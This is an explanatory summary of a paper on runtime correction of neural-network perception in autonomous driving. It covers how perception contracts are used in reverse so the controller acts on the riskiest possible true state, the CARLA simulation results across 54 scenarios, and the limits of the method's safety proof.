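*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method for correcting the network's output while the vehicle is driving. The method uses a perception contract, which lists the outputs that perception may give for each true state of the vehicle and its surroundings. The network's real outputs must always be on the list, which Miao and colleagues call conformance, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe for every output on the list.

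On the road, the controller has the network's output but not the true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. For each output, they find all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest. Suppose the network places a car 30 metres ahead, and the true distance for that output could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres. The controller then brakes as if the car were 22 metres away.

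They tested this in the CARLA simulator with a vehicle that follows a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the vehicle completed all 54 safely. With neural networks for detecting cars and lanes, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%:

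| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Modified Pure Pursuit** | 15 | 6 |
| **Modified Stanley** | 15 | 12 |
| **Simplified kinematic steering** | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected vehicle stays safe if the network conforms to the contract. But they had to estimate the contract from about 5,000 examples, using a second neural network that outputs a range of possible states. In new test data, the true state was inside the estimated range 91.2% of the time. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases in which the true state was outside that range. The large differences between controllers suggest that steering also matters, although each controller takes the vehicle through different states, where the perception errors may also differ.

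The proof also assumes that an action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all less risky ones. This is usually true for braking, since braking hard enough for a car at 22 metres is also enough for one at 33. But it can be false for steering. If the vehicle might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the left edge would be dangerous when it is actually near the right one.
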